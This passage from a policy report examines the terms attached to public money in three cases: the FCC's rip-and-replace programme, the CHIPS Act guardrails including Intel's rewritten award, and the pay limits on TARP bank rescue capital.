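|---|---|
| Finish removal, replacement and disposal | 8 May 2026 |
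| File a final certification that the work is complete | 18 May 2026 |
| Submit the last claims | 5 September 2026, or up to 120 days later on request |
| File a final spending report | 60 days after the claims deadline |
| Site visit and closeout | No fixed date |
| Keep records for audit | At least 10 years after the last payment |

Every recipient gets a site visit, usually after its last claim. Recipients must keep records for 10 years, compared with three under the ordinary grant rules.

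Ernst & Young's inspectors came to Stealth on 18 November 2025 to see six sites, but Stealth let them into four. According to Stealth's filings, the other two held 67 pieces of Chinese equipment that it had to remove and 81 pieces of replacement equipment. The FCC warned the company in April 2026 and received a reply the same day. The FCC redacted Stealth's explanation from the public notice but stated that the company had offered no evidence for it. In May, the FCC proposed a fine of $14,000, or $7,000 for each of the two sites.

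The FCC warned Stealth that the fine did not rule out repayment, so the company could still face a demand about 2,700 times as large. Under the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw, a recipient that breaks the law, the programme's rules or its own application commitments "shall repay" all the money it has received. It also loses its place in the programme, and the FCC must refer it to law enforcement. The FCC may also bar it from universal service subsidies, which for a rural carrier could be worse than repayment. The recipient first gets notice and a chance to fix the violation. Once repayment is due, *47 U.S.C. § 1606* requires the FCC to act immediately to recover the money.

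### Full conditions on partial funding

Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, leaving a gap of $3.08 billion. The FCC gave priority to carriers with two million or fewer customers, each of which could claim 39.5 percent of its approved costs. Level 3 Communications, which was outside the priority group, got nothing at that stage.

The FCC had made the programme conditional on Congress appropriating money, as GAO noted in its review of the rule. But the carriers' duties stayed the same when Congress appropriated too little. A carrier that accepted its first payment had a year to replace everything listed in its application, even though 60.5 percent of the cost was unfunded. Communications Daily's *Concern for Smaller Carriers Grows as Funding Push Falters* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the consultancy Summit Ridge asked the FCC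 what a carrier still had to do once its allocation ran out, and whether impossibility was an excuse.

The FCC dealt with the problem by granting extensions, which the law allows for up to six months at a time if the carrier is not at fault. By May 2024 it had granted 64, 52 of them at least partly because of the funding shortfall. The extensions kept carriers from breaching the terms but did not give them the money to finish. That spring, nearly 40 percent of participants reported that they could not complete the work without more funding (Light Reading's *FCC warns of 'significant consequences' without more rip-and-replace funds*), up from 19 percent in January (Telecompetitor).

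The head of the carriers' trade association told Inside Towers that some carriers had started early because Congress had assured them of full funding (*'Rip & Replace' Application Deadline Passes*). Eight organisations warned Congress that carriers would have to shut down service (RCR Wireless' *CCA, seven other orgs call for full rip-and-replace funding*). They had an interest in making the danger sound serious, but the warning is plausible because a carrier that must remove its old equipment and cannot afford new equipment has no network.

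In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. In April 2025 the FCC raised funding for the priority carriers to 100 percent of their original estimates, and Level 3 received the remainder, which covered 29.79 percent of its costs. The first payment of the new money, on 8 May 2025, reset the deadline to 8 May 2026. The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

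Some disputes over money continued after the program was fully funded. The estimates dated from 2022, and some carriers have reported higher prices since then. Two wireless companies are suing the government for more than $430 million that they say the FCC owes them (Broadband Breakfast's *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace Money* (2025)).

The spending figures don't quite fit the carriers' account. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than the first appropriation, so the fund as a whole had never run out of money, though individual carriers could reach their own ceilings. The shortfall probably did much of its harm earlier, when carriers had to decide whether to order a whole new network with only 39.5 percent of the cost assured.

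### Finished, delayed and withdrawn

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), sent to Congress on 15 June, gives the latest full count. Recipients had certified that the work was complete for 53 of the 126 priority applications, or 42 percent, and 12 applications had completed closeout. Six months earlier, the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) reported 13 certifications. That figure was low partly because some carriers that had certified completion on partial funding reopened their projects when the rest of the money arrived.

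Most of the other 73 applications had extensions. The count makes the delay look more widespread than it is, because one company, the Colorado carrier Viaero, accounts for 22 of them. The count also understates the security gain. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had removed and disposed of all its Chinese equipment and was late only in installing replacements. Viaero promised to remove its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026.

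To get more time, a carrier had to show what had gone wrong, why it was not at fault and what it had done about it. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for three towers. Viaero cited a shortage of power distribution units, which data centres were also buying. Rise had a migratory bird nest on one of its towers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*.

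The FCC denied an extension to a Texas school district that had blamed a worldwide memory shortage without explaining how the shortage kept it from finishing the work (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*). Carriers that got extensions had to add a timeline and a detailed account of their efforts to each later status update. In May the FCC said it expected no further extensions to be necessary, but by September it had granted more (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

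The FCC did not give the number of withdrawals in its June report, so it is impossible to say how many carriers left for lack of money and how many left because of the terms. By May 2024, carriers had filed at least one claim under 122 of the 126 approved applications, so they could have withdrawn at most four before claiming anything.

The carriers' status updates strongly suggest that lack of money was the main obstacle during the shortfall. In April 2024, 64 percent of carriers cited the lack of full funding. Two years later, with funding restored, the main complaints were supply delays (35 percent), labour shortages (15 percent), weather (15 percent) and permits or site access (11 percent). The reporting duties, inspections and repayment rule were not among the main complaints in either period. Slow reimbursement was the only common complaint that resulted from the programme's design.

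This is weaker evidence that carriers found the terms acceptable. A company that strongly objected to inspections would probably not have applied, and so would not appear in these figures. Once a carrier had taken the first payment, it also risked having to repay everything if it abandoned its commitments.

Texas 10, a former broadband provider, is the clearest documented case of exit. It removed all the Chinese equipment from its network but never replaced it. By July 2026 it had no operating income and expected to close by the end of the year, according to the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026). The FCC did not say whether the programme's costs or terms had contributed.

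### What invoices can prove

Paying against invoices greatly reduces how much money the government might have to recover. The FCC rejects unreasonable costs before paying them, and it classes less than 0.1% of the money it has paid as improper. That rate could rise, because most site visits come after a carrier's last claim and few recipients had reached closeout by June.

An invoice for a new radio does not prove that the carrier destroyed the old one. Texas 10 lost some of its Huawei or ZTE equipment during the project, yet certified that it had disposed of everything. It settled with the FCC for $10,000. Utah Broadband paid $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm the destruction of its equipment (Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*). The programme therefore needs inspections and a clawback as well as invoices. The FCC threatened in its *Enforcement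 Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026) to recover up to all of a carrier's funding if it could not produce its records. In these two cases and Stealth's, however, the FCC has sought only small sums. Full repayment may be too severe a penalty to use against a carrier that has done most of the work.

This caution means that carriers have to find cash or credit, because suppliers may not wait for the FCC to pay. The carrier Eltopia told the FCC that late reimbursement was holding up a shipment of Ericsson equipment. The average review time fell from about 28 days in early 2025 to 14 in early 2026. Even so, a carrier that claims $1 million a month would have nearly $500,000 under review at any time, plus whatever it had spent but not yet claimed. A large company could easily borrow that much, but a small cooperative might have to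 slow the work.

Paying in advance would remove this burden, but if a carrier failed to deliver, the government could claw back only what the carrier was able to repay. Texas 10 did not claim the cost of removing or disposing of the equipment it lost, so the FCC had no payment for that work to recover. If it had paid in advance, it would now be trying to get the money back from a company with no operating income.

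## CHIPS Act awards: limits on business in China, clawbacks and the rewritten Intel deal

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for companies that build semiconductor plants in the United States. The money was for building plants rather than protecting them, but its conditions limit recipients' other business far more than those of the telecom programme do. A chipmaker that accepted an award had to give up most expansion in China for ten years, and could owe the government the entire award if it broke that promise. In August 2025 the government rewrote the largest award, Intel's, dropping many of the conditions, and took a stake of about a tenth in the company.

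### Why a factory subsidy came with security terms

The United States designs many of the world's chips but made only about 10 percent of them when Congress passed the CHIPS Act. Congress wanted more plants at home so that the military and critical industries would not depend on foreign ones.

A subsidy for one plant frees the company's own money for another. Suppose a chipmaker has $10 billion to invest and receives $2 billion for a plant in Texas. It can spend $2 billion more in Shanghai, even if every federal dollar goes to Texas. Ordinary grant rules on allowable costs don't prevent this, so Congress added conditions, known as guardrails, on what recipients do with their own money and know-how.

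The Department of Commerce's rule *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), published on 25 September, restricts some old and simple chips as well as advanced ones. Commerce feared that more plants making cheap chips in China could destabilise the world market and drive out American producers, leaving the US military to buy from China.

The simplest guardrail covers the grant money itself. Recipients may not use it to build, modify or improve a chip plant outside the United States, according to the Commerce announcement reproduced in EMSNow's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*. They also may not spend it on goods or services from a "foreign entity of concern", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that runs the programme. The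 other two guardrails, which Commerce calls the Expansion Clawback and the Technology Clawback, cover the rest of the recipient's business.

### Ten years of limited growth in China

Under the Expansion Clawback, a recipient may not make any significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern" for ten years after the award. Those countries are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. In practice the ban is about China, where Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have plants. It also covers other companies in the recipient's corporate group, generally those linked by at least 80 percent ownership.

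The award agreement records the capacity of each plant the recipient already has in those countries. For a plant that makes chips, capacity is the number of silicon wafers it begins processing each year. An expansion is material if new physical space or a new production line raises that number by more than 5 percent. Building a new plant always counts as a material expansion, but installing better machines in the same space does not.

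The limits are looser for "legacy" chips. Processors and other logic chips count as legacy if they are from the 28-nanometre generation or older, which was advanced around 2011 and is still common in cars and appliances. The rule sets separate cut-offs for memory chips and packaging. Some specialised chips, such as those hardened against radiation or designed for quantum computers, do not count as legacy, however old the process used to make them.

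An existing legacy plant can grow by up to 10 percent over the ten years. To expand it further or build a new one, the recipient must show that the plant "predominately serves" the local market, meaning that at least 85 percent of its output, by value, ends up in finished products used in that country.

Suppose a recipient's plant in China makes 28-nanometre chips, and the agreement records its capacity as 600,000 wafers a year. The company builds an extra cleanroom, the dust-free space where chips are made, which raises capacity by 48,000 wafers a year, or 8 percent. The company is allowed to do this because the plant makes legacy chips and has grown by less than 10 percent, and it can sell the chips anywhere.

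Four years later the company adds another cleanroom with room for 30,000 wafers, or 5 percent of the original capacity. Under the rule the two projects are added together, so the plant has now grown by 13 percent and the company has to pass the 85 percent test. If the plant makes $500 million worth of chips a year and $350 million worth end up in products used in China, the local share is 70 percent and the second expansion is prohibited. Chips that a factory in Shenzhen puts into cars for Europe do not count towards the local share. If the plant made more advanced chips, even the first cleanroom would have broken the rule.

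### Research and licensing

The Technology Clawback bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licensing technology to one, if the work relates to a technology that raises national security concerns. It lasts for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than ten years.

Foreign entities of concern include terrorist organisations, companies under certain US sanctions or on Commerce's export blacklist, and anyone the Attorney General has linked to convictions for spying or export offences. They also include any company based in one of the four countries, and any company elsewhere in which those countries' governments, companies or residents together hold at least 25 percent of the votes, equity or board seats. For individuals, both nationality and location matter, so an Iranian working in Russia is an entity of concern but a Chinese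 engineer working lawfully in South Korea is not.

The covered technologies are certain electronics that already need an export licence on security grounds, plus a list of chips that Commerce considers critical to national security. The clawback is broader than export control law, so a company with a valid licence to share a covered technology with a Chinese partner could still lose its CHIPS award by sharing it. Commerce chose this because it reasoned that a company taking public money to strengthen American chipmaking should accept more limits than one that does not.

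Work already under way when the rule came out can continue if the company lists it in the award agreement. The Secretary may still require the company to end it as a condition of getting the money.

### From notification to repayment

A recipient must notify Commerce before any significant transaction that may materially expand its capacity in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies the details, including who owns the parties, what the plant makes and how much it will grow. Commerce can also open a review on its own and accepts tips from outsiders.

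Commerce consults the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and has 90 days to reach an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the company. The company then has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce has 60 more days to decide. If the company loses, it must stop the project and certify within 45 days that it has done so. A company that has already gone ahead, or that refuses to stop, must repay the full award unless Commerce agrees to a lesser remedy.

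| | Expansion Clawback | Technology Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | 10 years from the award | The term of the award |
| Advance notice to Commerce | Required | Not required |
| Does the breach have to be knowing? | No | Yes, but deliberate ignorance counts |
| Time to answer Commerce's questions | "Promptly" | Three business days, unless extended |
| Can Commerce accept less than full repayment? | Yes, through a mitigation agreement | No, if the recipient itself broke the term |

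A mitigation agreement lets a company keep some or all of the money if it takes steps to reduce the security risk. Commerce could not offer this under the Technology Clawback, because the act requires it to recover the full amount. A parent company could have avoided the clawback by taking the award through one subsidiary and doing the research through another, so Commerce added terms to the award agreements that cover related companies. If a related company does the prohibited work, Commerce can recover any amount up to the full award. A recipient therefore faces a stricter penalty for doing the work itself than for a related company doing it.

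Interest runs only from the final decision, so a company that received $1 billion in 2025 and lost a case in 2031 would have had six years' interest-free use of the money. It could also face suspended payments and civil or criminal penalties, but the main sanction is repayment, which is only as large as the award. The business a company gives up in China can be much larger. The clawback is therefore weakest against a chipmaker with a small award and large Chinese operations, which is also the kind of company that gives up the most by accepting the limits on business there.

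Commerce expected few violations and expected to spot them easily. New chip plants take years to build, and the trade press follows them closely. That is a good reason to expect easy detection under the expansion limit, but a weak one under the research limit, because two companies can exchange technical files without outsiders noticing.

### What the companies got changed

Commerce published draft guardrails in March 2023 and received 27 submissions. The submitters included chipmakers, a law firm, a union, a foreign government and trade groups such as the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023). The companies generally supported the guardrails in principle but criticized the definitions.

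The draft rule would have treated a company's transactions as significant once they totaled $100,000 over the life of the agreement, a small sum in an industry where a single machine can cost millions. Companies would also have had to keep records of every transaction above the threshold, whether or not it expanded a plant. Commerce dropped the figure and limited the record-keeping duty to actual expansions. Each award now sets its own threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*. This gives companies more flexibility, but outsiders can no longer tell from the rule alone which deals a chipmaker must report.

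Commerce also changed how it measures growth. Under the draft rule, it would have counted wafers by the month and could have treated a routine equipment upgrade as an expansion. Under the final rule, it counts wafers by the year and looks for new physical space or production lines, which are easier to check and do not change with demand.

Companies won many exceptions to the limits on joint research and licensing. They may license patents, which are already public, and take part in international standards bodies that have Chinese members. They may also share technology within their own corporate group, send chips to Chinese firms for packaging and testing, and service products they have sold. Without these exceptions, a recipient might have had to choose between the award and its ordinary operations.

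The draft also treated companies on an FCC security list as entities of concern. The 2019 law behind that list also created the programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Commerce removed this provision because the FCC might add companies to the list for reasons unrelated to the aims of the CHIPS Act.

Commerce refused to move the main thresholds. Companies asked for more than 5 percent growth at ordinary plants and for 15 or 25 percent at legacy plants. They argued that "predominately" should mean 50 percent of output, or at most 70, instead of 85. They also asked to count a chip as sold where they first shipped it, since they often do not know which products it ends up in. Commerce replied that the companies could develop ways to track this.

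In December 2023 Commerce amended the rule to make clear that building a new plant counts as a material expansion, according to NIST. The earlier definition had mentioned only existing plants, so a company might have argued that new ones were allowed.

Companies therefore won most of the changes they wanted to terms that would have disrupted everyday work, but very few that would have let them grow in China. Commerce's cost estimate reflects the same priorities. Commerce expected at most ten notifications a year, each taking two hours, or 20 hours across the industry. It left out the largest cost, the business that recipients would give up, reasoning that applicants would weigh that for themselves.

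### The other terms

Commerce's 2023 call for applications added several conditions besides the guardrails, some of which caused more public argument than the limits on China.

- **Profit sharing.** A company seeking more than $150 million had to share part of any cash flow well above its own forecasts, up to 75 percent of the value of its grant.
- **Buybacks.** The act bars recipients from spending CHIPS money on dividends or on buying back their own shares. Commerce also asked about their wider buyback plans for the next five years and favoured companies that promised restraint.
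- **Financial disclosure.** Applicants had to submit detailed models of costs, prices and expected production.
- **Information security.** Commerce considered how applicants would protect their plants and data, including against cyberattacks and foreign interference.
- **Workforce.** Applicants for more than $150 million had to explain how they would provide childcare for workers.

Commerce paid the grants in stages, as projects reached agreed milestones.

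### Objections, and who signed anyway

In March 2023 Mark Liu, chairman of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, called some of the conditions unacceptable and said the company would keep talking to the US government. Press reports at the time linked his complaint to profit sharing and the disclosure of operating details.

South Korean companies and officials worried that the financial models would reveal trade secrets, such as the share of chips made without defects. The companies also had more to lose from the expansion limit, because Samsung and SK Hynix make many of their memory chips in China. The South Korean government formally asked Commerce to loosen the limit.

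All three companies signed. TSMC finalised an award of up to $6.6 billion in November 2024, and in December Samsung finalised one of up to $4.7 billion and SK Hynix one of up to $458 million. By then Commerce had added the exceptions for routine business but kept the 5 percent limit. The companies' public objections now look more like bargaining than warnings that they would refuse.

Other changes had commercial causes. Samsung's final award was smaller than the $6.4 billion in its preliminary agreement because it had cut its planned investment in Texas. In December 2024, Microchip, an Arizona company that makes simpler chips, paused talks over a $162 million award. Its sales were falling, it had too much unsold stock and it was closing a plant, so it had little use for a grant to expand. These reasons do not show that the terms drove Microchip away, although it is sometimes cited as a company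 that turned down CHIPS money.

No chipmaker is publicly known to have refused an award because of the guardrails. One reason is that other rules often imposed much the same limits. US export controls introduced in October 2022 already restricted the equipment that companies could send to advanced plants in China. A separate tax credit for chip plants, initially worth 25 percent of the investment, carries a similar ban on expansion, so a company that wanted the credit had to accept most of the guardrails' limits even if it never applied for a grant.

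As in the telecom programme, though, a company that disliked the terms could simply not apply, which would leave no refusal to record.

### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Intel won two awards in 2024. In September it was awarded up to $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme under which its plants will make chips for the Defense Department. The main award, about $7.9 billion for commercial plants, followed in November. By August 2025 the government had paid $2.2 billion of the main award.

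That month President Trump called on Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him at the White House on 11 August. Soon afterwards Commerce demanded shares in return for the rest of the money.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on a WIRED report about court documents. According to Intel's notes of a call, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told the company's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary for the directors recorded that he accepted they could refuse but warned that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved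 the deal two days later.

Under the agreement of 22 August, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion and receive up to 433.3 million shares, at an average price of about $20.47 each, according to Intel's notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2025). Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) puts that price at about 20 percent below the market price.

Of that money, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the main award, and Intel received it on 27 August. The other $3.2 billion is for Secure Enclave, and the government will pay it as Intel does the work. Intel placed the shares for this part in escrow with a third party, and the government gets them as it makes the payments.

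If some of the Secure Enclave money is still unpaid for any reason when the programme ends, the government gets half of the remaining shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. Unlike a clawback, this term could let the government gain from its own failure to pay. If $1 billion went unpaid, 50 million shares would be left and the government would receive 25 million of them, worth $500 million at the deal price.

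The government also got warrants, which give it the right to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each until August 2030. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. The warrants don't forbid Intel from selling control of the foundry, but they discourage it. If Intel sold control while its shares traded at $30, the government could buy at $10 below the market price and gain about $2.4 billion at the expense of other shareholders.

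### What Intel no longer has to do

In return, Commerce released Intel from much of the original agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amendment of 27 August lists the changes.

| Condition of the main award | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before each payment | Removed |
| Share project cash flow above set levels | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires | Removed |
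| Limit chip plant expansion in countries of concern | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with entities of concern | Kept |
| Spend the award only on US plants, not on dividends or buybacks | Kept |
| Not transfer control of the company to prohibited foreign entities | Kept |

The rewritten deal also removed most of the other restrictions. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion, the full value of the main award, on eligible costs, which gave the government some assurance that the money had gone into plants. But the government gave up the power to withhold payments if Intel failed to finish them.

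The Commerce Department devised the profit-sharing requirement itself and could trade it for something else. It could not simply waive the limits on business in China, because they come from the CHIPS Act. Intel may still have to repay some or all of the awards if it breaks a remaining term.

Whether Intel got a good deal depends on what would have happened to its grants otherwise. If it was certain to meet its milestones, it would have received the money anyway, and it gave up roughly 10 percent of the company for faster payment and fewer conditions. If the administration would have held back the money, Intel may have had to give up the shares to get paid at all. The Secure Enclave part is harder to defend as a good deal for Intel, which still has to do all the work under that programme's terms and now gives up shares for each payment.

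Tan may not have valued the grants highly. According to CTech, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Tan had told him he did not want the CHIPS money, though neither man explained why.

Intel also described drawbacks of having the government as a large shareholder. It makes 76 percent of its sales outside the United States, and the government's stake could bring it under other countries' subsidy laws. Other agencies might try to turn their own grants to Intel into shares. The government must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, which reduces the influence of other investors, but it can vote freely on anything that would harm Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to comply with the deal.

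### Is the Intel deal lawful?

The CHIPS Act authorises grants, loans, loan guarantees and some other agreements, but it does not expressly allow the government to take shares in exchange for a grant it has already awarded. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped write the act, said that Congress never intended the government to take a large stake in Intel. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised or void.

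Commerce's best argument is probably a clause that lets the Secretary make agreements on terms the Secretary "considers appropriate". Commerce faces the same difficulty that Homeland Security did with its diversity and election terms, because a condition needs a basis in statute. A judge might accept a shareholding as a financial term like profit sharing, which also aimed to give taxpayers a return. That argument would be stronger if Commerce had announced the term before Intel applied.

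In March 2026 Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the directors and Lutnick in Delaware state court. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) calls it a derivative suit, meaning one brought on the company's behalf. He argues that the directors breached their duties by giving in to extortion and that the government's purchase was illegal. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

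Intel has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that its board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The directors could also reasonably have feared what would happen if they refused. That fear might excuse them without making the government's demand lawful. The court is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

### Shares become a regular condition

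The administration also reopened awards to companies other than Intel. Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that he was renegotiating some of the Biden administration's awards, which he considered too generous, to get the companies to invest more. His main example was TSMC, which had raised its planned US investment from $65 billion to $165 billion.

In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that TSMC executives had discussed returning the company's subsidies if the government asked for shares. The administration then indicated that it would not seek stakes in companies that were increasing their US investment. TSMC could do without the subsidies, since its $6.6 billion award was only about 4 percent of its planned spending. Intel, which agreed to give the government shares, was in a much weaker position because it was losing money and had recently replaced its chief executive.

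Commerce has since included equity stakes in new awards. In December 2025 it agreed to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for a total of $874 million, each conditional on Commerce receiving a minority stake. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reports that GlobalFoundries, an established chipmaker, is to get up to $300 million, Kepler up to $245 million and Multibeam up to $140 million.

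These companies are in a better position than Intel was because they know about the shareholding before they sign and can compare it with the cost of raising money from private investors. Even so, a former assistant secretary of defence argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that the administration has stretched federal law in about 30 such deals, and welcomes the Intel lawsuit as a check that Congress has failed to provide.

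The Intel deal also gives companies reason to be more careful with any award that pays out over several years. Intel signed its main agreement in November 2024, and nine months later the government demanded new terms for money it had already promised. Intel could not have predicted this from the clauses on China or profit sharing. A cautious recipient would now try to get more of the money early and avoid starting a project that it could not finish without the later payments.

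### Has Commerce ever used a clawback?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of Commerce recovering money under either the Expansion Clawback or the Technology Clawback.

The Commerce Department has taken back CHIPS money for reasons unrelated to the two guardrails, which restrict expanding in China and sharing technology with Chinese companies. In August 2025 it moved to recover up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre, arguing that the arrangement had been unlawful from the start.

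The lack of guardrail cases fits Commerce's prediction that the threat of repayment would deter violations, but it is too early to attribute much of it to that threat. Commerce finalised most of the large awards only in late 2024, and a company planning to break the expansion limit would need years to build the plant. Export controls have also discouraged much of the same investment. Commerce could also have settled a case without announcing it, since it can negotiate a mitigation agreement and the rule does not require it to disclose one.

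## Bank rescue money in 2008 and 2009: measured refusals over pay limits

Researchers have measured how the conditions on the US Treasury's 2008 rescue of American banks, above all limits on executives' pay, changed private firms' willingness to take public money. The rescue was not meant to improve security, but refusals of it are easier to study than refusals of security grants and CHIPS awards, which are hard to count. Listed banks publish their accounts and their executives' pay, and many told investors what they thought of the offer, so economists could compare the banks that refused with those that accepted.

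### What the banks signed

Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 3 October 2008 and gave it $700 billion. Its largest part was the Capital Purchase Program, in which Treasury bought shares in banks to strengthen their finances. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam 2021) reports that Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions.

Most banks sold preferred stock to the Treasury, which pays a fixed dividend and normally carries no vote. A bank could sell an amount equal to 1 to 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are), up to $25 billion. The dividend was 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that. A listed bank also gave Treasury warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15 percent of the investment. For the first three years, banks needed Treasury's permission to raise their ordinary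 dividends or buy back shares. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends on the preferred stock, Treasury could appoint two directors to its board.

A listed bank with $4 billion in risk-weighted assets could therefore raise up to $120 million. For the full amount, it would pay $6 million a year and give Treasury warrants to buy $18 million of its shares. It did not have to lend any of the money, although Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson later called lending the whole purpose of the program.

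The US Treasury's rule of 20 October 2008 set four conditions on pay, which applied only to a bank's chief executive, chief financial officer and three other best-paid executives. Bonuses for these executives could not encourage excessive risk, and the bank had to recover any bonus based on figures that turned out to be wrong. The bank could not make large severance payments, known as golden parachutes, to these executives or deduct more than $500,000 of each one's pay from its taxable income. Treasury officials kept these terms narrow because they feared stricter ones would discourage banks from joining the rescue programme.

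Nine large banks had little choice about taking the capital, so their acceptance does not indicate whether the terms were attractive. On 13 October officials called their chief executives to a meeting and told them to accept the money for the good of the country. All nine agreed within four hours and received $125 billion between them. Paulson later said he would have made it clear, if necessary, that they could not refuse. He wanted both strong and weak banks to join so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan 2015) also distinguishes the largest banks, which came under pressure, from the rest.

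Robert Wild, a corporate lawyer, told the National Law Journal (2009) in January that he expected nearly all US banks to accept the money and the pay restrictions, because boards found the offer "too good to pass up". A month earlier, Treasury had admitted that it had no process for checking whether banks obeyed the pay rules.

### Congress tightens the terms

On 4 February 2009 Treasury proposed stricter pay limits, including a $500,000 cap on executives' annual pay apart from long-term stock, but said they would not apply to existing investments. On 17 February President Obama signed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which rewrote the pay rules for every institution that had received or would receive TARP money, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Overview of the Executive Compensation Provisions of the American Recovery and Reinvestment* (2009) explains. Treasury dropped its proposed cap.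 The table shows the main changes, including details that Treasury added in June.

| Term | October 2008 | After the 2009 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses | Must not encourage excessive risk | Also limited to one-third of total pay, in stock; the number of staff covered depends on the size of the investment |
| Severance pay | No payment worth three or more times the executive's average yearly taxable pay, bonuses included, over the previous five years; covers five executives | No payment for leaving, for those five and the next five best-paid staff |
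| Recovery of bonuses based on wrong figures | Five executives | Those five and the next 20 best-paid staff |
| Shareholder vote on pay | Not required | Required, but not binding |
| Pay already awarded | No review | Treasury could review past awards to 25 people and try to negotiate repayment |

The banks had agreed in advance to changes of this kind. Experian's *A revisit to the business risk of TARP* described a short clause near the end of the standard contract that let Treasury amend any provision, without the bank's consent, to comply with later federal statutes. The clause made the legal position clearer than in the Intel renegotiation, but it did not limit what Congress might add.

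Treasury also set up two offices to enforce the rules, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011). One certified compliance by all recipients, and the other reviewed pay at the companies that had needed the most help.

The same act made it easier for banks to leave the program. Under the original terms, a bank repaying within three years first had to raise new capital from private investors. Congress removed that requirement, though banking regulators still had a say. The pay limits ended once a bank had bought back Treasury's preferred stock, according to Mondaq's *Stimulus Package Imposes Stringent Limits on Executive Compensation for TARP Participants*.

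### Who refused

Banks that were approved for rescue money and then declined it are the most informative group. Regulators encouraged banks that seemed likely to be rejected to withdraw their applications, so the banks without rescue money included healthy ones that did not want it and weak ones that could not get it. Looking only at approved banks excludes most of the weak ones.

*Executive compensation restrictions* (Cadman, Carter and Lynch, 2012) compared banks that accepted the rescue money with banks that were approved for it but refused. Of the 263 listed banks in the sample, 35, or 13 percent, refused. These banks tended to pay their chief executives more, according to Hayward's (2012) summary of the study for Boston College, where Carter taught. Even if pay was the reason for all 35 refusals, 87 percent of the approved banks accepted the terms.

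The main rival explanation is that the 35 banks needed the money less. They later had capital ratios similar to those of the banks that accepted, and lent as much. Since the accepting banks had just received extra capital, the 35 had probably been stronger to begin with or had raised money elsewhere. If stronger banks also paid their chief executives more, high pay would be correlated with refusal even if no executive cared about the limits. Carter acknowledged the researchers did not know exactly why the banks refused. She also saw a benefit for taxpayers, since the pay limits may have kept out banks that could manage without help.

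In *Assessing TARP*, Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012) studied a wider group of banks, including some that never took part. They found that strong banks tended to opt out. The banks that received capital had sound assets, but financial distress would have been costly for them and they posed a risk to the wider system. They also concluded that concern about pay limits led some banks to reject the money and others to leave the program. About half of all listed banks took no money, whereas Wild had predicted that nearly all would take part.

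Researchers can adjust for differences in financial strength only as far as they can measure them. In a crisis, managers usually know more about future losses than their published accounts show, so one bank could have needed the money much more than another with the same capital ratio.

A later study, *TARP from the Banks' Perspective*, found no effect of pay on whether banks accepted the money. The researchers read transcripts of earnings calls from 120 listed banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Six had been forced to take the money. Of the other 114, 14 did not apply, seven were rejected, seven declined after approval and 86 accepted.

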